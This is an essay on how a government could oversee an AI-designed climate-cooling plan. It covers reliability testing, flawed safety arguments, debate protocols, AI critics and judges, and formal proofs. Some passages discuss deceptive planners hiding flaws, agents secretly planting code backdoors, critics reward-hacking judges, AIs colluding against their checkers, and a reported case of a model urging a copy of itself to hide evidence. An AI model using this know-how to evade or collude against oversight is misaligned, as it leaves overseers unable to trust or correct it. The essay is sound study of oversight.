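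The pattern fits his explanation, but solar farms differ from nuclear plants in many other ways, including being simpler and facing fewer safety rules. A comparison between similar projects would be more convincing. By Flyvbjerg's account, Madrid extended its metro at about half the usual cost and twice the usual speed, partly by repeating a simple station design. This supports the case for modularity, though he presumably chose Madrid because it did so well.

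The data also mostly concern losses that people can recover from. A project that costs twice as much as planned is a serious failure, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a better one. We can't infer from cost overruns how much staging reduces the risk of a disaster that nobody can undo.

The cooling project is only partly modular. The government could build ten aircraft and improve the design before building the next ten, or fly them for a year before adding more. But all the flights affect one atmosphere, so the second year isn't a fresh attempt as the second solar panel is.

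Stages also protect the government only if it is willing to stop. After it has built a fleet and hired thousands of people, officials will have reasons to explain away a bad result. The government could reduce this temptation by publishing beforehand which measurements would lead it to end the program, and by letting outsiders take them.

### A thousand trials without a failure

A long run of successful trials rules out common failures much better than rare ones. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

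p ≈ 3 / n.

After a thousand trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This is good enough for many purposes, but if a failure would kill ten million people, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 expected deaths each time someone carries out the plan. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

Aviation engineers often need far lower failure rates than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer system that should have only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10^10 hours on average, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few for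 a reliable estimate.

Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement would not make the testing practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed the first six bugs from one program, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the same trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before. Similarly, the government would learn little about a cooling program's rarest failures from seeing its early stages go well.

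Testing is more practical when people can speed it up. For a system that handles one input a day but can process ten a second during tests, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a waiting time of about 1.3 years. With enough realistic data, the government could test a program this way if it reads satellite data and decides once a day whether to stop the flights. Nobody can speed up the stratosphere itself to test how it would respond.

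Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only "relatively modest" claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international safety standard also recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Engineers who need more assurance have to rely partly on arguments about how the system works, including formal proofs.

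### When the calculation may be wrong

An argument can give a much lower figure than any test could. But then the overseer also has to consider how likely the argument is to be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The report estimates P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the reader wants to know

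P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the one in a billion given in the report. If a flawed argument meant a one in ten chance of catastrophe, the total would be about one in 10,000. The report's figure makes almost no difference to either total.

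It is not pessimistic to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a particle collider safety argument that needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

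This collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival despite natural collisions of the same kind. But anyone making that argument must live on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the gap and still found that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw is not the same as the chance of a disaster.

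*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, using a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment contained an error. It calls this a ceiling on the risk, which could be far lower because colliders probably wouldn't destroy the Earth even if the assessment was flawed.

Nobody knows what value to give P(X | not A) for an untried plan. There is some reason to think it is low if the planner is honest, since most mistakes in a long calculation don't hide a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues set aside deliberate fraud, but a deceptive planner would choose errors that do hide one, so P(X | not A) could be close to 1. The overall risk would then be about as high as the chance that the planner had deceived the reviewers with a false argument.

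These calculations can change which plan looks safest. Suppose that for each of two designs, a flawed argument would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe:

| | Calculated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design with new chemistry | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 in a million |
| Design with familiar chemistry | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in a million |

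The new design has a calculated risk a thousand times lower, but the familiar one is about five times safer.

A separate argument can help if it still works when the main one fails. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider would create black holes. According to the analysis, such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then the ones that cosmic rays produce would be dangerous too. If they could lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or astronomers would have noticed stars disappearing.

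The government could look for cooling designs with a similar backup. It might argue from laboratory tests that the particles don't damage the ozone layer. If the tests are wrong, the particles will still fall out within two years of the last flight, which limits how long they can do damage. This is a strong reason to choose reversible plans, because reversibility helps even when the government doesn't know which of its calculations is wrong.

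Some people object that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risks of the cooling project don't cancel out, because people can name plausible ways for both action and inaction to go badly.

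### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the Largest U.S. Nuclear Explosion* says the bomb used a new solid fuel in which 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and scientists hadn't realised how much the fuel would add to the explosion. Ord and colleagues attribute the mistake to lithium-7, which the designers left out of their model, but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the government was still keeping the exact cause secret.

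*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. According to the National Security Archive, the Navy had drawn that area to keep observers away, not to protect health. The United States then created a danger zone ten times as large.

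The designers were experts in one of the best-understood sciences and knew that the stakes were high. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that such people can still leave something important out of a model. They picked it as a dramatic example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The designers got the size of the explosion wrong by a factor of two or more; they hadn't calculated a tiny risk that then came true.

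Planners handled this kind of ignorance better in an earlier test. In 1952, before a 10.4-megaton explosion, they moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship for three days because nobody knew what fallout such a large bomb would produce. No measurable fallout from that explosion reached Ujelang. But before Castle Bravo, planners left people on Rongelap, more than 100 miles from the explosion, and had to evacuate them after the fallout arrived. Moving them beforehand would have protected them from the error in the calculation, even though nobody had found it.

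For the cooling project, a similar precaution might be to store a year's food for the regions that depend on the monsoon. This would help whether the rains failed because of the particles, a volcano or something nobody had considered. The government would need other precautions against war.

### Learning from losses

Some safety methods allow a limited amount of harm and use it to become more careful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes one for AI systems that make many decisions in a row. Before each decision, several weaker AI overseers score the possible actions. The method penalises each action in proportion to the difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, such as doing nothing. It then picks the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty.

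The method adjusts the weight of the penalty, λ, after each decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here the loss is between 0 and 1, η sets the size of the adjustment, and α is the average loss people will accept. The method becomes more cautious after a loss above α and less cautious after a loss below α. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

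The test of the method used 300 real software problems. For each problem, an AI agent wrote three solutions. The agent had a 50% chance of receiving secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough one. A weaker model then reviewed each solution in ten calls.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Problems solved | Solutions with a planted hole |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious | 12.0% | 0% |
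| Target of 5% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Target of 25% | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Always the most thorough | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The method came close to its targets, which is impressive given how little the reviewers knew, but it did so partly by letting some holes through and then reacting. With a target of 5%, one complete loss raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless decision lowers it by 0.05η, so nineteen harmless decisions cancel the increase from one complete loss. That may be reasonable for software, where programmers can often fix a hole after they find it, but nineteen harmless decisions don't make up for a climate disaster that can't be reversed.

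The guarantee also says little about the start. Writing λ* for a weight high enough to force the cautious default every time, the average loss after n decisions is at most

α + ((λ* − starting λ) / η + 1) / n.

For n = 1, the limit is more than 1 whenever the starting λ is below λ*. Since no loss can exceed 1, the limit then allows any result on the first decision. With a higher starting λ, the method chooses the default at first, but each harmless decision lowers λ until the method may take a risk. If up to 20 more decisions can pass before a loss becomes visible, the limit rises by 20/n, which weakens the guarantee further.

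Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It could still help with parts of the cooling project where mistakes are recoverable, such as the daily flight schedules, where a bad choice might waste some fuel. But the method needs a default action that does no harm, and doing nothing about the climate may be harmful.

### Choosing no plan

The earlier calculation of what waiting is worth gave doing nothing a value of 0. Suppose instead that continued warming is worth −100. Acting now still has an average value of 40. The study now gives

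0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) − 10 = 50,

so it improves the result by 10 rather than 30. If doing nothing is worth −150, the study only breaks even. There is a 20% chance that it brings bad news, and the government can then only exchange a loss of 200 for a loss of 150, so the study is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is exactly what it costs.

Delay can have the same effect. If doing nothing is worth 0 in the long run but each year of waiting subtracts 3, a ten-year study uses up the whole advantage of 30. The case for caution is therefore strongest when waiting does little harm and soon brings useful information. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA could have postponed the launch until a warmer day, and the delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives.

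*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that those engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. It argues that people often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is itself one of the options. If a government rejected all thousand cooling designs, it would still be relying on a forecast of the warming, and that forecast could also be wrong.

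Yudkowsky's view of AI shows how much the alternative can matter. In item 4 of his list, he argues that people can't just decide not to build dangerous AI. He expects that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. He thinks that if all the powerful groups held back, they would only delay the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. He therefore says he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out a pivotal act, as long as the chance of it killing more than a billion people was below 50%. Someone who thought the world could get by without a pivotal act would find that risk unacceptable.

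The overseer should be especially careful if the planner also supplies the forecast of what will happen if nothing is done. A deceptive planner could get a bad plan approved by exaggerating the danger of waiting, without hiding anything in the plan. An honest planner could also exaggerate the danger by mistake. The government has its own climate scientists and decades of measurements, so it can check a forecast of continued warming better than a forecast of what a new design will do.

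If the government rejects every design, it can still cut emissions, build sea walls, breed heat-tolerant crops, and ask the planner for designs that are easier to stop. If these measures raised the value of not cooling the planet from −150 to −50, the study in the example would again be worth doing.

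## Using other AI systems and formal proof to check plans

The government could ask a second AI system to look for flaws in each cooling design, or ask the planner to prove that certain failures can't happen. This would let people use work they can't do themselves, as long as they can tell whether the criticism or the proof is any good.

### Two systems and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whichever system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

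In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, without comparing beaches or climates. If both systems argue well, each attacks the other's weakest claim, and the debate follows one line of argument down to a point that a person can settle.

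This can work even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose a planner claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. A critic asks the planner for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. The two counts have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. The critic picks a wrong one, and the planner has to split that half in turn. After ten rounds only one number is left, perhaps 1,001, and the planner has to claim that it is prime. The judge divides it by 7 and finds that the claim is false. Forty rounds are enough to check a count of the primes below a trillion.

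The same idea applies to the safety of plans. If H(x, e) again means that plan x causes serious harm in circumstances e, a safe plan exists if

there is an x such that, for every e, H(x, e) is false.

Perfect debaters could settle this in one exchange. The planner names x, the critic names the worst e, and the judge works out H. Longer debates handle longer chains of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes many questions about who can force a win in a game. A judge who only checks a finished answer is limited to NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that if a debate can decide a question, it can do so in O(log n) steps, so doubling the size of the question adds only a fixed number of steps.

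These theorems assume debaters that never miss a winning move. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that experiments are needed to show whether real systems find it harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their small experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of six-pixel debates. The setup helped the honest program because neither program could lie about a pixel and the dishonest one had to choose its wrong digit in advance. When the dishonest program could change its answer during the debate, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

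### When nobody can show the judge the answer

Every pixel in that experiment was a fact the judge could see. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

A debate about a cooling design would often end at a claim the judge can't check. The planner might say that the particles won't clump at full density, and the critic might disagree. Both could cite evidence from volcanoes and laboratory work, but neither could show the judge how the particles behave in the stratosphere. The debate would still be useful if it showed that the whole disagreement depends on one collision rate that a laboratory can measure, because the government could then pay for that test. But if the disagreement depends on how a neighbouring country will respond to the thousandth flight, the judge has to choose between two forecasts.

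Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a system that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. This protects the judge from false confidence. But if systems win every debate about an untried plan this way, the government learns nothing about which design to choose.

Simulations with random elements cause another difficulty. If each step of a simulation is determined by the one before, the critic can find a false step by repeatedly halving the run, as with the primes. But suppose the monsoon has an even chance of being good each year, and the planner presents a twenty-year run in which every year is good. No single year is implausible, so there is no false step to find, yet the chance of such a run is about one in a million. A critic could expose this trick by counting the good years. Irving and colleagues don't think there is always such a simple way to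 detect a trick, and they left the problem open.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the example with primes, the critic could always tell which half contained the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that when people debated physics questions, the critic couldn't always do this. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. The paper calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

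Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. Always being able to identify a false one would let an honest debater factor the number, so the best they can do is reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, though, they found no such easy way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

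These arguments are fairly simple to construct. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion were false. He assumes it is true, then repeats the process. If the conclusion is false and the claims are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten claims is false. He can use that false claim to support his conclusion without knowing which one it is, so questioning him won't reveal it.

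Checking random steps of a long argument is a weak test of whether it is sound. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal mistake, a judge who checks 50 random steps has a 95% chance of missing it. Finding no mistake therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 1/0.95, which is about 0.07 bits of selection.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument with every step written out for a human judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide for the honest side.

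Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or if its conclusion would still be right despite a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write down steps a layperson could check. This matters for plans because they want an AI that recommends a plan because of its consequences to tell people what those consequences are, and debate was one way to enforce that.

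### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job. The *prover* still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the other system, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one smaller claim, states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defends that claim in the next round. The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly.

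Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator says that one of them is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average that is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so the obfuscated argument earns nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average gain with effort not much greater than the prover's own. The estimator's effort grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

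The honest prover pays for this protection, because an estimator can also cast doubt on a sound argument by lowering its estimates slightly. To win, the prover needs a *stable* argument. If each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion must satisfy

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

for some fairly small number ρ. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims, ρ is 10. Ignoring constant factors, training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of times the argument divides. With d = 3, that is 64 debates in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

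The prover loses when it can't find a stable argument, even if it is right, so the method tends to reject good plans rather than accept bad ones. In the cooling project, the claim that a design lowers the temperature could rest on several kinds of evidence, and might still hold if one of them turned out to be wrong. The claim that no neighbouring country will attack the aircraft is much less stable, because it is false if even one country attacks.

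The guarantee also assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim and that the final human judgments are right. It concerns averages over many questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, guaranteeing that a trained prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly requires each of the two conditions on its arguments to hold for all but about 1 in 25,600 questions. Even then, the government could not tell from the guarantee whether the answer about its one cooling design was among the wrong ones.

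An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error.

### People as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might just believe whichever side they already agreed with. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

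Debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the wrong one, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison favours debate, but the people who saw debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of their improvement could have come from losing confidence in a wrong belief and guessing. The best result for human judges came from combining their answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

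People can also judge criticisms of a piece of work instead of the work itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), each person at the first level compared two answers to a question, wrote a critique and gave an answer. At the next level, people compared two of those critiques, and so on. The 32 participants had university degrees but found many of the questions hard. The table shows how often they gave the right answer.

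| What people judged | People's work, school mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B's work, harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B's work, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, they answered alone | 66.3% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Two answers | 82.5% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| Two critiques as well | 90.6% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 93.8% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

People did much better with the AI systems' answers than alone, and better than the systems themselves, whose answers were right 63.3% of the time in mathematics and 52.3% in English. But most of the benefit came from the first one or two levels, and when people judged AI work, the last level made them slightly worse.

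Judging critiques may also help partly because people see more attempts at the question. To allow for this, the researchers compared each level with a majority vote that used the same amount of work. On school mathematics, the highest level got 93.8% right and the best vote got 91.2%, a difference of less than two of the 64 questions. The results show that people can use critiques well, but they are weak evidence that judging gets easier with each level.

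### Weaker AI systems as judges

Judging debates about a thousand long designs would take people too much time, so the government might want an AI system to do it. It might trust an older, weaker system more than the latest one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In some runs, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

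In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's assessment to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic that is no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions probably won't help much.

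Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument. They also suggest testing beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The government could run this test cheaply on aircraft designs with known faults, but not on cooling programs, because none has been finished.

Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed their answers in groups, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer. The opposite happened in groups of more varied judges.

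Results also depend on what the judge has to find. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent that. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker on a general rating, a gap at which the weaker system would win about 1 in 11 direct comparisons. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

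| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side in an argument about a factual question | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program that secretly misbehaves | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Every link in such a chain has to hold, so a chain of three links that each hold 80% of the time works only 51% of the time.

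A cooling design with a hidden flaw resembles the programs more than the factual questions, which is discouraging. But stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones. The programs were also short, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026. The figures are better evidence that success varies a lot between tasks than that a government would fail nine times in ten.

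### Training a planner against a critic

A planner trained on a fixed judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

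Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic. This matters more, because someone who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster, but adding a round in which the solver could reply to the critic made up for this.

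The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, its critiques grew longer until it won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points properly. Kenton and colleagues think critics probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They could see the problem because they knew the right answers. If a critic persuaded the government to reject all thousand cooling designs, the government might not know whether the designs were bad or the critic had learned how to win.

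### Would the critic side with the planner?

The discussion so far has assumed that the critic tries to beat the planner. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems for honesty, but worried that the two could then agree on the same lies. They also noted that a system might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win. Engels and colleagues warned that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

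Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to collude even when one is assigned to check the other. In item 35 of his list on MIRI's site, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer hides a program in its design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them. The checker recognizes this and approves the design, while the people see nothing wrong. The two AIs don't need to exchange messages beforehand.

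The checker's choice depends on what it can gain. Suppose it values the reward for reporting the flaw at R and its share of the plan's results at S, and thinks the designer will keep its side of the bargain with probability q. It gains by staying silent if

qS > R.

Human conspirators often distrust each other, which makes q low. Yudkowsky thinks very advanced systems could raise q almost to 1 by examining each other's code, or a program built into the plan, and confirming that the promise is binding.

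Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and in a 2022 essay that people can make this kind of collusion unlikely, because a conspiracy has to include every system that could expose it. They can give the critics different training, knowledge and tasks, keep them from remembering earlier rounds or communicating outside the debate, and reward each for finding faults that the others missed. A system with no goals beyond a limited task would also place almost no value on S in the formula, however large a share of the universe it was offered.

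The disagreement is therefore largely about what kind of systems people will have. If capable planners and critics all have long-term goals, Yudkowsky's bargain is possible even if nobody trained them to cooperate. If people can get superhuman criticism from systems without such goals, Drexler's arrangement looks much safer. People might not be able to tell which kind they have, since a critic waiting for a good bargain could report flaws faithfully until one became available.

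Today's evidence settles little of this. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both the solver and the critic, and the critic still attacked the solver's work because training rewarded it for doing so. But OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Neither case involved systems that could verify each other's promises.

Adding critics helps less if they are copies of one model, since they might all side with the planner. One honest critic among several is enough only if the government can confirm what that critic reports. If it can't, the other critics could call the report mistaken, and the government would have to decide which of them to believe.

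### Proofs about a model of the world

It doesn't matter who produced a mathematical proof, or why, if people can check every step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to use this property to make AI systems safe. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *specification*, which states what must or must not happen;
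- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a similar guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of breaking the specification. ARIA, a British research funding agency, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools of this kind, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director.

Suppose the government specifies that there must never be more than a million tonnes of particles in the stratosphere. The world model says that at least 20% of the particles fall out every month, and the plan releases at most 200,000 tonnes a month. If the month begins with no more than a million tonnes, it ends with at most

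0.8 × 1,000,000 + 200,000 = 1,000,000 tonnes.

The stratosphere starts empty of these particles, so the limit holds after the first month, and therefore after the second and every later month. This argument covers every schedule within the monthly limit, and it would be just as valid if a deceptive planner had written it.

But if only 10% of the particles really fall out each month, the total can approach two million tonnes even though the proof has no mistake, because the proof covers only the model. The designers of Castle Bravo could have had a flawless proof about a model that left out lithium-7, and the explosion would have been just as large.

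*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection. The world model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. For example, the government could assume that only 5% of the particles fall out each month. To stay under the limit, the plan could then release no more than 50,000 tonnes a month, a quarter as much.

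This kind of caution works well for a quantity with a known range, but much less well for the reactions of other countries. A model that allowed neighbouring countries to do anything, including starting a war over the first flight, would be cautious enough, but no cooling plan could pass. To approve any plan, the government has to rule out some reactions, which means relying on a political forecast again. Also, if the specification doesn't mention rain, a plan that shifts the monsoon can fully meet it.

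AI systems can learn world models from data instead of having people write them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that people can analyse formally, and points to research in which the error from simplifying the world is measurable. An overseer could use that measurement to decide how large a safety margin to leave in situations like those in the data. It would be much less useful for particles at a density nobody has tried.

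*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use. Unsafe decisions can also come from errors in the observations, the system's memory, the way it scores plans, the execution, or the feedback it later learns from. In the cooling project, a perfect model of the atmosphere wouldn't help if the instrument that measured the particles read 30% too low.

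The planner shouldn't supply the world model unless somebody else can check it. A deceptive planner that has to prove its plan safe can put the flaw in the world model's assumptions, which the verifier doesn't check. The government's scientists would have less to read than a whole design, but they would have to check those assumptions themselves because a proof can't.

### Mathematics that a machine can check

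This difficulty almost disappears in pure mathematics, because a theorem only has to follow from its axioms. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone can run the checker on these proofs before relying on the results, without trusting OpenAI or the model. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

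Lean would have rejected Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem at the step that didn't follow. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and mathematicians can agree on most of the definitions.

The same tools can check some parts of a plan for the physical world. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates might require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and leave less precise claims to the debaters. The government could demand machine-checked proofs that the flight schedule never sends two aircraft to the same place at once, and that the software stops the flights whenever its instruments report too many particles. A machine could also confirm that the limit of a million tonnes follows from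 the model. But only measurement can show whether 20% of the particles fall out each month, and nobody has axioms that determine what the neighbouring countries will do.

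## Judging the planner instead of the plan

People often accept work they can't check because they trust whoever did it. Few passengers could assess a flight plan, but they board because they have reasons to trust the airline. If the government can't tell whether a cooling design will work, it might look for similar reasons to trust the planner.

Nate Soares of MIRI sorted the possible reasons into three kinds. He imagined someone about to launch an AGI to carry out a pivotal act, and asked what could make that person at least 50% confident that it would go well:

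- *Assessing the output.* People have read the plan and know what it will do, so the AI's motives no longer matter.
- *Understanding the reasoning.* People may not know what the AI will do, but they understand its thinking well enough to know that it is looking only for good results.
- *Precedent.* The AI has done many similar tasks, and people have corrected the faults that appeared.

If people can't assess the plan directly, they have to rely on understanding the AI's reasoning and on precedent from its earlier work. Understanding the reasoning requires a way to read the AI's thoughts that works even if the AI would rather hide them. Precedent requires tasks that resemble the decisive one but are safe to fail.

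Soares expected all three to fail for a pivotal act. He thought his case against understanding the reasoning was the weakest, though he noted that developers train AI systems rather than design them and so know little about how they think. Precedent may be all the government needs for a flight schedule, but Soares couldn't think of a pivotal act that people could safely rehearse. He also assumed that an early AGI could overpower the rest of the world, which would make every mistake far more dangerous.

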